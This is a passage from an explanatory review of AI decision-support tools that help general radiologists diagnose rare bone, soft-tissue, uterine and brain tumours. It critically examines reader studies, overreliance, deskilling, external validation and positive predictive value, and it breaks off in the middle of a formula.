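# AI support for general radiologists diagnosing rare cancers: benefit, overreliance and loss of skill

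## Rare cancers, general radiologists and AI decision support

AI decision support in radiology is software that analyses a scan and gives the radiologist a finding, a probability or a list of possible diagnoses, while the radiologist makes the decision. It seems well suited to rare cancers, because a radiologist who works across the whole body may see a given rare tumour only a few times in a career, and the doctors who know that tumour well work in a small number of specialist centres. Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025), in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, reviewed 325 studies and suggested that such systems could help non-specialised radiologists diagnose these tumours. They also judged that the field was at the proof-of-concept stage, and found no product for these tumours on the US regulator's list of approved imaging AI.

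AI decision support may improve general radiologists' diagnosis of rare cancers. Radiologists may also follow the software when it is wrong, and after months or years of use they may become worse at reading images without it. These are separate empirical questions, and evidence of better diagnosis does not settle the other two.

### How rare a rare cancer is

The usual European definition of a rare cancer is one with fewer than 6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, which the cancer registry project Surveillance of Rare Cancers in Europe (RARECARE) proposed in 2008. RARECARE's 2015 list has 198 such cancers, which together make up 20–24% of all cancers in Europe, the United States and the United Kingdom, according to *A single centre experience of patients with rare cancers* (2025).

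The threshold for calling a cancer rare is a convention. *Proposal for a New Classification of Rare Cancers* (2025) notes that American researchers have used 15 per 100,000. Even when the European threshold is applied to both regions, *Incidence and survival of rare cancers in the US and Europe* (2020) classes thyroid carcinoma as rare in Europe but common in the United States.

Bone sarcomas, the cancers that start in bone, fall far below both thresholds. Gerrand, Amary and colleagues (2024), in *UK guidelines for the management of bone sarcomas*, put their incidence in Europe at about 0.85 per 100,000 a year, a seventh of the European threshold. They make up 0.2% of all cancers. England has about 580 new patients a year, including those with giant cell tumour of bone, a locally aggressive growth that seldom spreads.

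If England has 3,500 radiologists (an assumed figure), each works for 30 years, and each patient's first scan to show the tumour goes to one of them at random, then each radiologist sees roughly 580 × 30 ÷ 3,500, or about five, of these patients in a career. Excluding giant cell tumours lowers the average to a little over four. With all the tumours included, a headcount of 2,500 would give seven, and 5,000 would give three or four. The figure for the United States is similar. *Pathobiology and Precision Management of Benign and Malignant Bone Tumors* (2026) cites an estimate of 3,970 new bone and joint cancers there in 2024, which is about three per career if the country has 40,000 radiologists.

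In practice, cases are spread unevenly among radiologists. England has five bone sarcoma centres, so radiologists there see many of these patients and others see fewer. But most patients have more than one scan, and several radiologists may look at the images. The estimate of five cases per radiologist also covers all bone sarcomas, of which the UK guideline lists 26 types. Adamantinoma, a slow-growing tumour that usually arises in the shin bone, accounts for at most 1% of bone sarcomas. On the same assumptions, fewer than one radiologist in twenty would ever see a case.

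### Trainees, general radiologists and subspecialists

A trainee (a "resident" in the United States) is still learning radiology. A general radiologist has qualified, often decades ago, but has no subspecialty training in the tumour or body region concerned. A subspecialist has that training and usually sees such cases regularly. The label depends on the scan, so an expert in brain imaging is a general radiologist when reading a knee scan.

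Studies of AI often recruit trainees as their inexperienced readers, but trainees are a poor substitute for general radiologists because they are new to the work and make mistakes on ordinary scans. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026), consultants who checked 993 acute scans found discrepancies in 14.5% of the trainees' reports, and 5.6% were serious enough to alter the patient's management. General radiologists learned to read such scans long ago. Their gap in skill is narrower, and further years of general practice do not seem to close it.

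The best evidence for this comes from second readings. *Second opinions in orthopedic oncology imaging* (Rozenberg, Kenneally and colleagues, 2018) covers 571 patients referred to a tumour service in Philadelphia, where musculoskeletal radiologists reread scans that had first been read elsewhere. A discrepancy counted as clinically significant if the first radiologist had missed or misread something that changed the diagnosis, treatment or follow-up. There were clinically significant discrepancies in 27.9% of cases when the first reader had no musculoskeletal fellowship (extra training after qualification), and in 9.2% when the first reader had one. The radiologists without the fellowship had an average of 19 years of experience since their basic training, compared with 11 for those with it.

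The raw gap probably overstates the effect of the fellowship itself. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 3.8, which fell to 1.36 after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and body part, and for the radiologists' experience, workload and type of practice. The second readings could also be wrong, and the second readers had more information because surgeons and radiologists discussed each case at a weekly conference. But the second reading matched the laboratory diagnosis in 93% of the 128 patients who had one. The first reading matched it in 83% of cases when a musculoskeletal radiologist had made it, and in 60% otherwise.

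*Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (Chalian, Del Grande and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,326 outside reports with second readings by subspecialists and found clinically important differences in 26.2% of them. The rate was 36.3% among the 911 tumour examinations. When the readings differed and a later pathology result was available, the second reading was correct in 82% of examinations.

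Discrepancy rates for brain imaging are lower and vary more. *The role of specialist neuroradiology second opinion reporting* (Briggs, Flynn and colleagues, 2008) recorded major discrepancies in 13% and minor ones in 21% of 506 second opinions that neuroradiologists gave on general radiologists' scans. But a systematic review, *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018), includes a study of 1,081 emergency head CT scans in which neuroradiologists found clinically significant errors in only 0.4%. Much of this variation is due to how patients were selected. Neurologists requested most of the second opinions in the 2008 study, presumably because the cases were difficult, while the emergency scans were unselected. The tumour rates of a quarter or a third also come from selected patients, whom a tumour surgeon had already thought worth a second look, so they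 are a poor guide to error rates in a general radiologist's ordinary work.

### Noticing, judging and naming a tumour

A radiologist reporting on a tumour has to notice it, judge whether it is benign or malignant and, if possible, name its type. The report can go wrong at any of these steps, and general radiologists do better at some than at others.

*Grading and characterization of soft tissue tumors on magnetic resonance imaging* (Vanhoenacker, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2012) tested separately how well radiologists graded tumours and how well they identified the tumour type. Over ten years, a Belgian community hospital sent the MRI scans of 155 patients with soft tissue tumours to a national registry. One of two general radiologists, with 12 and 14 years of MRI experience, wrote the first report on each scan. A panel of at least two experts then read the scan without seeing that report.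 Tissue samples established the diagnosis in 90 patients, 26 of whom had malignant tumours.

The general radiologists were good at judging whether a tumour was malignant. They correctly classified 23 of the 26 malignant tumours and 52 of the 64 benign ones, while the experts correctly classified all 26 malignant tumours and 57 benign ones. The difference of three missed cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.25), but the experts' lead in overall accuracy, 92% to 83%, was statistically significant. Both groups failed to name the specific type of about half the malignant tumours. The experts named 13 of 26 correctly and the general radiologists 10, according to the published count, although the paper's own list of cases gives 11 for the general radiologists. These general radiologists may have been better than most, since they had been receiving the experts' reports on their own cases for years.

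Rozenberg and colleagues found that radiologists without a musculoskeletal fellowship saw the abnormality but misread it in 21.2% of cases, and missed something important altogether in 6.7%. Chalian and colleagues also found that most discrepancies were in interpretation. Neither study could count tumours that nobody noticed, because those patients were not referred to a tumour surgeon.

A general radiologist needs much less than a full diagnosis to refer a patient. Gerrand and colleagues call for further investigation if an X-ray shows bone destruction, new bone formation, or swelling of the soft tissue or the periosteum, the membrane that covers the bone. They want patients with a suspected bone sarcoma to reach a specialist centre before anyone takes a biopsy, because a badly placed biopsy can lead to the loss of a limb or even of the chance of a cure. The threshold for referring soft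 tissue tumours is just as low. Noebauer-Huhmann, Vanhoenacker and colleagues (2023), in *Soft tissue tumor imaging in adults*, set out the consensus of 46 musculoskeletal radiologists from 12 European countries that any patient whose MRI findings are suspicious, or merely indeterminate, meets the criteria for referral, and that the centre can give an opinion on the images remotely. Tang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable diagnostic delay in primary malignant bone tumors*, similarly argue that worrying bone images should lead to an expert assessment rather than a presumed tumour type.

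So the radiologist must notice the lesion and decide whether they can confidently call it benign. The specialist centre works out whether a malignant-looking lesion is an osteosarcoma or a Ewing sarcoma.

Naming a benign lesion correctly matters because a specific benign diagnosis ends the investigation. The European guideline allows a radiologist to stop at a typical lipoma or ganglion cyst. The danger is mistaking a cancer for a specific benign lesion, as the Belgian general radiologists did with all three cancers they missed. They reported one of these, a lymphoma, as a schwannoma (a benign nerve tumour). Rozenberg and colleagues show a similar case, in which the first report attributed a mass on a woman's shin to a haematoma (a collection of blood), but the mass proved to be a sarcoma.

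### What the software shows, and when

Different forms of decision support help with different parts of this work. A box or heat map helps the radiologist notice a region of the image, and the radiologist can check it by looking there. A probability, such as an 82% chance of malignancy, helps with judging a finding. A ranked list of diagnoses, such as osteosarcoma first, Ewing sarcoma second and bone infection third, helps with naming it. A drafted report does all of this in prose, but the radiologist has to spot anything it omits.

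The form of the software's output probably affects how well a reader can catch its mistakes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a doctor can check a flagged region easily, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. Sánchez offers this as a hypothesis to explain why AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy but not in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. If it is right, it is a problem for AI diagnosis of rare tumours. Tang and colleagues note that even experienced radiologists and pathologists struggle to tell a low-grade chondrosarcoma from an enchondroma, a benign cartilage tumour. A general radiologist who sees "enchondroma" at the top of a list would need the expertise that the list is meant to supply in order to check it.

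A radiologist may not need a long list of possible diagnoses to decide whether to refer a patient. If the software ranks a haematoma first and a sarcoma third, and the radiologist cannot rule out the sarcoma, the lesion is indeterminate, which is enough for referral under the European guideline.

When the radiologist sees the AI output also matters. If it is on the screen from the start, it can influence where the radiologist looks and what comes to mind first. Alternatively, the radiologist can read the scan unaided and commit to an opinion before seeing the output and deciding whether to change it. This takes longer, but it leaves a record of the unaided judgement, which makes it possible to count how often radiologists changed a wrong answer to a right one after seeing the output, and how often they did the reverse. Sánchez favours forming one's own view first and treating the output as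 one more piece of evidence, but presents this as a conceptual framework, not as a tested remedy.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Most studies of these tools report the same few measures. The table shows ten invented knee X-rays, four with a malignant tumour, and the probability of malignancy that an imaginary model gives to each.

| X-ray | Truth | Model's probability of malignancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
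| A | malignant | 90% |
| B | malignant | 80% |
| C | benign | 70% |
| D | malignant | 60% |
| E | benign | 40% |
| F | malignant | 30% |
| G | benign | 25% |
| H | benign | 20% |
| I | benign | 10% |
| J | benign | 5% |

Suppose the hospital treats 50% or more as a positive result. The model then flags A, B, C and D. Sensitivity is the share of malignant cases that the model flags, which is three of four, or 75%, because it misses F. Specificity is the share of benign cases that it does not flag, which is five of six, or 83%, because it wrongly flags C. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 30%, the model also flags F and E, which raises sensitivity to 100% but lowers specificity to 67%. Many doctors would accept that trade-off when deciding whether to refer a patient.

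The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the cut-off. It can be calculated by pairing every malignant case with every benign one and finding the share of pairs in which the malignant case has the higher probability. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs, and the model ranks 21 of them correctly. It fails on D against C, F against C and F against E. The AUC is 21 ÷ 24, or about 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. A high AUC means that a good cut-off may exist, but the hospital may not have chosen it.

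These measures don't include the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged patient has cancer. It falls as the disease becomes rarer, so a table in which four patients in ten have a tumour gives a much higher value than would apply to a rare cancer.

### Relying on the software, and losing skill

Imagine a 15-year-old with a sore knee. The X-ray shows slight periosteal swelling, and the cause is an osteosarcoma.

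Overreliance means following the software when it is wrong. For example, the model gives a malignant tumor a 5% chance of malignancy, and a radiologist who would otherwise have referred the patient reports a sports injury. Underreliance means rejecting the software when it is right, as when the model gives the same tumor a 90% chance and the radiologist still reports a sports injury. Both errors occur in particular cases, and a researcher who knows the true diagnosis can count them.

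Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over evidence against it, is one cause of overreliance. A radiologist who thinks a swelling looks bad but dismisses the concern because the model estimated the risk at 5% is showing automation bias. A radiologist who accepts the 5% because they don't know what the swelling means has also over-relied on the model, but without overriding any contrary evidence they had in mind. This second situation may well be common with rare tumours. Physicians can also defer too much to human advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels.

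Deskilling takes longer to appear. It is a decline in a skill that someone already had, measured without AI after a period of working with it. For example, a radiologist reading alone might catch nine out of ten such swellings, work for two years with software that marks them, and then catch seven with the software switched off. A trainee who has used the software since the first week of training might also catch seven without it, but if they never caught nine, they failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it. Researchers need a measurement from before the AI was introduced to detect deskilling, and a comparison with trainees who learned without AI to detect failure to acquire skill.

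A general radiologist who sees about five bone sarcomas in a career has little skill to lose in identifying them. Relying on AI could instead weaken the habit of checking the edge of the bone and doubting an easy explanation, which radiologists practise every working day on X-rays that turn out to show nothing worse than a sprain.

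## Osteosarcoma or giant cell tumour: knee X-rays read with and without AI

Osteosarcoma is a bone cancer whose cells make new bone. On an X-ray, this bone usually appears as white patches in or around the tumour, which are a strong clue to the diagnosis. In some patients, the X-ray shows only a dark area where the tumour has destroyed normal bone. Radiologists call these osteosarcomas osteolytic. A giant cell tumour of bone produces the same kind of dark area, and both tumours often occur around the knee.

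The World Health Organization classes osteosarcoma as malignant and giant cell tumour as intermediate. Osteosarcoma can spread early, so most patients need chemotherapy as well as an operation that removes the tumour with a margin of healthy tissue. Surgeons can often scrape a giant cell tumour out of the bone and save the joint, but doing the same to an osteosarcoma would leave cancer behind.

### The knee X-ray experiment

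Shao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for differentiation of osteolytic osteosarcoma and giant cell tumor*, tested whether software could help radiologists tell the two tumours apart. They collected knee X-rays from four Chinese referral hospitals, covering 333 patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed after surgery. Patients with osteolytic osteosarcoma were 19 years old on average and those with giant cell tumours 32, but the age ranges overlapped widely.

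The researchers trained a neural network on 217 patients from one hospital. They tested it on 116 others, 62 from the same hospital and 54 from the other three. Of the 116, 34 had osteosarcoma and 82 had a giant cell tumour. The model was right in 108 cases (93.1%).

Sixteen radiologists from six referral hospitals read the 116 cases with and without the model, with four to six weeks between readings to help them forget the cases. Shao and colleagues grouped the readers by their years of reading musculoskeletal X-rays and took a majority vote within each group. With the model, the vote of the five juniors, who had two to five years of experience, rose from 72.4% correct to 91.4%. The vote of the seven intermediate readers rose from 88.8% to 90.5%, and that of the four seniors, who had more than eight years, rose from 87.1% to 89.7%.

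The published p-value for the juniors' improvement is 0.051, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it does not match the published counts. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the number of cases that went from wrong to right with the number that went from right to wrong. The juniors' vote was wrong in 32 cases without the model and in 10 with it. However much those two sets of cases overlap, the test gives a p-value of about 0.001 or less, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of cases. The small number of readers is a bigger worry, because the five juniors differed greatly.

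| Junior reader | Correct without the model | Correct with the model | Change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.6% | 86.2% | +33.6 |
| 2 | 55.2% | 87.9% | +32.7 |
| 3 | 81.0% | 90.5% | +9.5 |
| 4 | 75.0% | 80.2% | +5.2 |
| 5 | 78.5% | 92.2% | +13.7 |

The average gain was 19 points, but without readers 1 and 2 it would have been 9.5. Guessing at random would give an accuracy of about 50%, and answering "giant cell tumour" every time would have given 70.7%. So readers 1 and 2 could barely tell these tumours apart without the model, and their scores with it may mostly reflect how willing they were to adopt its answers.

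Shao and colleagues built a simple formula from the patient's age, sex and affected bone. It scored 81.0%, the same as the best junior reading alone. The juniors had most trouble with patients aged 21 to 30. Their vote was right in 18 of those 30 cases, while the model was right in 29.

Three of the four seniors improved, by 1.8, 3.4 and 5.2 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. In total, 11 of the 16 radiologists improved, which means only three of the seven intermediate readers did. With the model, nine readers finished the 116 cases 1 to 15 minutes sooner, four took 5 to 10 minutes longer, and three took the same time.

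### When the readers and the model disagreed

The best of the 16 radiologists scored 90.5% without AI, so all of them would have done better by copying the model. They would still have misdiagnosed eight patients, because the model mistook two osteosarcomas for giant cell tumours and six giant cell tumours for osteosarcomas.

Shao and colleagues do not report how the readers answered those eight cases. The 16 readers gave 128 answers in total with the model's help, and comparing these with their unaided answers would have given a first estimate of overreliance. The two osteosarcomas matter most, because a reader who recognised one unaided and then deferred to the model would have changed a correct cancer diagnosis to a wrong one.

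The published totals give a minimum for underreliance if the readers could see which tumour the model favoured. Reader 4 gave 23 wrong answers with the model's help. The model was wrong in only eight cases, so reader 4 must have rejected its correct answer in at least 15. The same calculation gives a minimum of eight cases for reader 1, six for reader 2, three for reader 3 and one for reader 5. The totals give no minimum for overreliance, because any of the five readers could have followed the model in all eight of its mistakes or in none.

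*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined how radiologists changed their answers when using AI, but for a different rare disease, osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones brittle. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with the disease, first alone and then with a commercial AI tool. When they changed an answer, they moved towards the AI's answer 74.6% of the time. Of those changes, 82.8% led to a correct result and the rest to an error. Their average accuracy per examination still rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, even though the tool alone scored 74.8%.

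A model's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help radiologists, because they may reject good advice or accept bad advice. Deng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for ultrasound-based differentiation of soft tissue liposarcoma from benign masses*, compared a model with four radiologists on 95 patients, 25 of whom had liposarcoma, a soft tissue cancer. The model missed one liposarcoma, while two trainees missed eight and seven. The study did not test how many the trainees would have missed with the model's help.

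Readers did see the model's output in another ultrasound study, *Deep learning driven diagnosis of malignant soft tissue tumors*. One junior reader's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.69 with AI and another's from 0.80 to 0.85, so the weaker junior with AI still did much worse than the stronger one without it.

### Juniors as stand-ins for general radiologists

Years of experience are a poor guide to whether a general radiologist is more like the junior or the senior readers in Shao and colleagues' study. Someone with 20 years of ordinary practice has reported far more knee X-rays than any of the juniors, but may have seen fewer osteosarcomas than a junior at a referral hospital, where patients with these tumours are concentrated.

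General radiologists probably have less room to improve than these juniors. Without AI, the five juniors averaged 18 points below the four seniors. The general radiologists in the Belgian study by Vanhoenacker and colleagues were only nine points below the experts at judging malignancy. Those general radiologists may have been better than most, and the tumours and scans were different, but their results suggest that the juniors' average gain of 19 points is more than general radiologists should expect.

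The 91.4% accuracy with the model also comes from a vote among five juniors, which is not how hospitals diagnose tumours. Voting cancels out some individual mistakes, so the vote was about four points more accurate than the juniors' average individual score, both with the model and without it. A single junior using the model was right 87.4% of the time on average.

The bigger problem is that a general radiologist may not need to choose between these two tumours. Both destroy bone, which is enough reason under the UK guideline to refer the patient to a specialist centre, where the tumour can be identified.

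For a general radiologist, the dangerous mistakes are overlooking the dark area or taking it for something harmless. According to *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis*, general radiologists often come across bone tumours as incidental findings, so they may not be looking for one. Every X-ray in the knee experiment showed one of two known tumours, with no healthy knees, infections or harmless cysts, so the experiment could not test whether AI prevents such mistakes.

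### Benign or malignant tumours of the sacrum

Judging whether a tumour is benign or malignant is closer to a general radiologist's task. In *Deep learning ensemble models for CT-based differentiation*, Yin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested software for this on CT scans of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine. Surgeons may be able to treat a benign tumour there with a smaller operation that spares the nerves, while malignant tumours often need chemotherapy, radiotherapy and surgical removal.

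The researchers developed the model on 514 patients from one hospital and tested it on 55 from two others, of whom 36 had malignant tumours and 19 benign ones. Six radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, read the 55 scans without the model, then read them again four weeks later with its predictions.

| Reader | Sensitivity, alone → with AI | Specificity, alone → with AI | Accuracy, alone → with AI |
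| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior | 65.3% → 76.4% | 63.2% → 76.3% | 64.5% → 76.4% |
| Mid-level | 81.9% → 84.7% | 65.8% → 76.3% | 76.4% → 81.8% |
| Senior | 83.3% → 93.1% | 78.9% → 81.6% | 81.8% → 89.1% |
| Model alone | 88.9% | 63.2% | 80.0% |

As in the knee study, the juniors' accuracy improved the most with AI, but they were still less accurate than the model alone. This time the seniors improved too, and with AI they were more accurate than the model alone. Each pair of readers made 72 judgements on malignant tumours, and with AI the seniors got seven more right and the juniors eight more.

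The juniors' gain in specificity is harder to explain. The model alone correctly classified 63.2% of the benign tumours, the same rate as the juniors without AI, yet with its help they reached 76.3%. They could not have achieved this by copying all its answers. They may have followed the model only when its probabilities showed high confidence. But they may also have improved with practice, since all six radiologists read the X-rays first without AI and then with it. The gain also rests on only five more correct answers out of 38.

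### Fibroids and uterine sarcomas

Telling benign tumours from malignant ones has more immediate consequences in the uterus. Uterine sarcomas are rare and difficult to biopsy, and on MRI they can look like fibroids, which are common benign growths. A surgeon who expects a fibroid may remove only the growth, or cut it into pieces to remove it, and either operation can spread a sarcoma.

In *Development of a deep learning method for improving diagnostic accuracy* (Toyohara, Sone and colleagues, 2022), six radiologists read the MRI scans of 200 women with fibroids and 63 in the sarcoma group, which included some tumours of uncertain malignancy. They read the scans first without AI and, a month later, with a deep learning model's estimate of how likely a sarcoma was. For the three radiologists with two to four years of experience and no board certification, sensitivity rose from 47.6% to 87.8%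 and specificity from 91.5% to 93.7%.

The other three readers are more relevant because they are closer to qualified general radiologists than the juniors in any of these studies are. Toyohara and colleagues call them specialists because they were board-certified radiologists with 8 to 14 years of experience. The paper does not mention any subspecialty training, though some of the three may have known pelvic MRI well.

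The software helped them much less. Their sensitivity rose from 71.0% to 83.1%, their specificity fell from 93.8% to 91.7%, and their accuracy rose from 88.3% to 89.6%. Neither increase was statistically significant. Sarcomas make up only 2–3% of uterine tumours, so even if these changes are real, readers using the software on 1,000 tumours, 25 of them sarcomas, would find about three more sarcomas but mistake about 20 more fibroids for sarcomas.

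The software's advice was also probably better than it would be for new patients. The researchers tried 32,768 combinations of MRI sequences, chose the ten that worked best on these same 263 patients, and gave the radiologists the averaged results. They did not test the model at any other hospital.

None of these sarcoma studies describes its readers as general radiologists. *Enhancing knee MRI bone marrow lesion detection with artificial intelligence* tested generalists, but on bone marrow oedema, a build-up of fluid in the bone that is common on knee MRI. With AI, the readers' sensitivity rose from 79.3% to 85.4% and their specificity from 88.9% to 93.9%. This shows that software can help general radiologists with a finding they know well. The result may not apply to rare tumours, because general radiologists have much less experience of them to draw on when the software is wrong.

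### Experts who prepare the model's input

Some of these systems rely on expert input. In the sacral study, an experienced radiologist outlined each tumour by hand. A general radiologist using that software would need an expert to do the same, or would have to outline the tumour without an expert's knowledge of where it ends. The knee model analyses the whole X-ray, so it does not need an outline.

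The dependence is greater in *Conventional MRI‐Based Semantic Features for Differentiation of Pediatric Medulloblastoma and Ependymoma* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of childhood brain tumours. Their model distinguishes medulloblastoma from ependymoma, two tumours that grow in the same fluid-filled space at the back of the brain. Three junior radiologists using the model were 83.2–85.8% accurate on 113 children from hospitals that had supplied no training data, and three seniors using it were 85.0–86.7% accurate.

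But the model worked from features that senior radiologists had already assessed on each scan. One was a "sea anemone" pattern, seen after injection of a contrast agent in about 40% of the medulloblastomas and none of the ependymomas. The juniors were therefore given a probability based on a senior colleague's observations. A general radiologist working alone would have to recognise this pattern before the software could use it.

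In *Development and validation of a multi-modal MRI-based deep learning framework*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) set a harder task, with five possible types of tumour in the spinal canal. Seven radiologists read the scans of 281 patients from two outside hospitals. The three juniors gained the most from the model, with increases of 7.9% in accuracy and 20.1% in sensitivity. The software located each tumour, but radiologists then checked the locations against the pathology findings and corrected any errors by hand. In ordinary practice, a radiologist reading a new patient's scan does not have those findings.

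## A bone tumour model tested at other hospitals

The knee and sacrum models were tested on only 54 and 55 patients from hospitals that had supplied no training data. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger external test. The researchers trained a model on X-rays from one Chinese hospital to separate benign bone tumours from "non-benign" ones, which included malignant tumours and intermediate ones such as giant cell tumour. Of the hospital's 471 suitable patients, they used 282 for training, 94 for tuning and 95 for an internal test. They then tested the model on 1,867 cases from elsewhere.

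Those cases came from a public collection that Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Radiograph Dataset for the Classification, Localization, and Segmentation*. The collection has 1,867 images, 1,525 of benign tumours and 342 of malignant ones, according to *Enhancing YOLOv11 with Large Kernel Attention and Multi-Scale Fusion*. Li and colleagues report 1,867 as the number of patients. Some patients probably appear more than once, which would make the published confidence intervals too narrow. Li and colleagues also report that the cases came from three centres. Two of these are Radiopaedia and MedPix, which are online collections of teaching cases, according to *A generalizable large-scale foundation model for musculoskeletal radiographs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The other is a group of three Chinese hospitals.

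### Pretraining on medical images

A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and 282 patients are far too few to set them all from scratch. Pretraining sets them first on a different task that has plenty of examples. Li and colleagues' best model went through four steps:

1. The network learned to label the images in RadImageNet, a collection of 1.35 million medical images from 131,872 patients, with 165 possible labels. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce the errors. A network trained this way comes to respond to edges, textures and shapes that are common in scans.
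2. The researchers kept those weights but gave the network a new output, the probability that a bone tumour is non-benign.
3. They continued the training on their own patients, using only the part of each X-ray inside a box around the tumour. They flipped, shifted, resized and slightly rotated these crops, so that the network saw many versions of each tumour.
4. They chose a cut-off of 34%, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity on the training patients.

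The usual alternative is to pretrain on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million everyday photographs. The same network reached an external AUC of 0.669 after pretraining on photographs and 0.738 after pretraining on medical images. A model using hand-designed measurements of the tumour's shape and texture scored 0.694 at the original hospital and 0.518 externally, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

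However, medical pretraining did not make the network more sensitive at its chosen cut-off. In the external test, the version pretrained on photographs detected 60.7% of the non-benign tumours, and the version pretrained on medical images detected 57.2%. The medically pretrained version had higher specificity, correctly identifying 74.8% of the benign tumours compared with 70.9%.

Adding the patient's age and the tumour's location did not change the AUC at the original hospital and lowered it from 0.738 to 0.708 at the other hospitals. Age helps identify many bone tumours, but how much it helps depends on which patients a hospital receives.

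### What the model missed

| Measure | Original hospital (95 patients) | External test (1,867 images) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.785 | 0.738 |
| Sensitivity | 80.0% | 57.2% |
| Specificity | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Non-benign share of tumours | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 82.8% | 40.8% |

The AUC fell only a little, but sensitivity fell by 23 percentage points. The model could still rank the tumours moderately well, and sensitivity fell partly because a cut-off chosen at one hospital did not suit the others. A lower cut-off would have caught more of the tumours but caused more false alarms. To choose a new cut-off, a hospital needs many of its own cases with confirmed diagnoses, and few hospitals have enough for rare tumours.

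The two sets of X-rays differed in several ways. The external images had much higher contrast. Osteochondroma, a common benign growth, made up 40.4% of the external tumours but 5.9% of those at the original hospital, a referral centre where most of the tumours were non-benign.

The model had the most trouble with giant cell tumours. Its error rate on them was 0% at the original hospital and 62.4% externally (58 of 93 cases), mostly because it called them benign. The 0% should be read with caution because the original hospital had only 32 giant cell tumours. A test set of a fifth of its patients would include about six, and a model that gets six out of six right could easily have a true error rate of 30%. Even so, the external result is bad. Li and colleagues think the model mistook these tumours for less aggressive lesions because they look similar.

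The two datasets also seem to classify giant cell tumours differently. Li and colleagues count 1,432 benign tumours in the external set, and adding the 93 giant cell tumours gives the 1,525 that are labelled benign in the public collection. A model that labels a giant cell tumour benign therefore matches the collection's label, even though the patient still needs specialist treatment.

Most of the tumours that the model missed were cancers, not giant cell tumours. With a sensitivity of 57.2%, it missed 186 of the 435 non-benign tumours. Of those 186, 58 were giant cell tumours and 128 were cancers. The test set had 342 cancers, of which 298 were osteosarcomas. Even if the model missed all 44 of the other cancers, it also missed at least 84 osteosarcomas (28%). Li and colleagues describe its detection of osteosarcoma as robust, which seems overstated.

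The model also did worst on small tumours, which a general radiologist is more likely to want help with. Among the smallest quarter of the external lesions, it identified 54 non-benign tumours and missed 78, compared with 91 identified and 49 missed among the largest quarter.

### The radiologist has to find the tumour first

In the workflow that Li and colleagues propose, the radiologist notices a lesion and draws a box around it, and the model then estimates whether it is benign. The model analyses only what is inside the box, so it cannot help with a lesion that nobody has noticed.

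Unnoticed lesions are part of the problem. Ciechanowicz, Kotrych and colleagues (2025), in *Delay in Diagnosis and Treatment of Bone Sarcoma*, reviewed 36 studies. In one, doctors had read the first X-ray as normal in 35% of the patients, and these patients waited much longer for a diagnosis. In another, doctors misread the first X-rays of 8 of 30 patients with pelvic sarcomas as normal or as showing a stress fracture or arthritis. Some of these tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray. A model that needs someone to draw a box around the lesion first would not have caught the others in time.

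The external test also used boxes supplied by the public collection. A general radiologist's box may be less accurate, particularly if the edge of the tumour is hard to see. Li and colleagues tested the effect of inaccurate boxes by shifting each box at random by up to 30%, 50 times per case. The model with medical pretraining still had the highest average AUC of the models they compared, so a slightly misplaced box is probably a smaller problem than a missing one.

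### Two radiologists with the model's help

Two musculoskeletal radiologists read the 95 internal test cases and 100 of the external ones, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with the model's predictions and heat maps of the areas that had most influenced it.

| Reader | Internal AUC, alone → with AI | External AUC, alone → with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years' experience | 0.683 → 0.665 | 0.580 → 0.600 |
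| 15 years' experience | 0.621 → 0.754 | 0.760 → 0.820 |

The radiologist with 15 years of experience improved on both sets, although the gain on the external set was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The other radiologist's scores hardly changed. Li and colleagues suggest that less experienced readers may find it harder to use a model's predictions, perhaps because they are unsure what to do when they disagree with the model.

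Two readers are too few to show how experience affects the benefit from AI. They also differed in many other ways, presumably including how much they trusted the software. The reader with 15 years of experience did worse than the other on the internal cases without AI, so had more room to improve on them. Shao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their knee study, where juniors gained the most.

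The external scores of the radiologist with 10 years of experience are more informative. This reader had an AUC of 0.580 alone, and the model had 0.738 on the full external set. Someone who often deferred to the model should have scored well above 0.600. This reader probably ignored it most of the time, though only a count of the changed answers could confirm that.

Both readers were subspecialists, so the experiment did not test the general radiologists Li and colleagues have in mind when they recommend the model for triage. The cases were hard even for these musculoskeletal radiologists, who scored only 0.58 to 0.76 alone.

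### What a positive result means when cancer is rare

Li and colleagues propose that general radiologists could use the model to pick out suspicious lesions for a specialist and filter out benign ones. Whether that would work depends on the positive predictive value, which follows from three numbers:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

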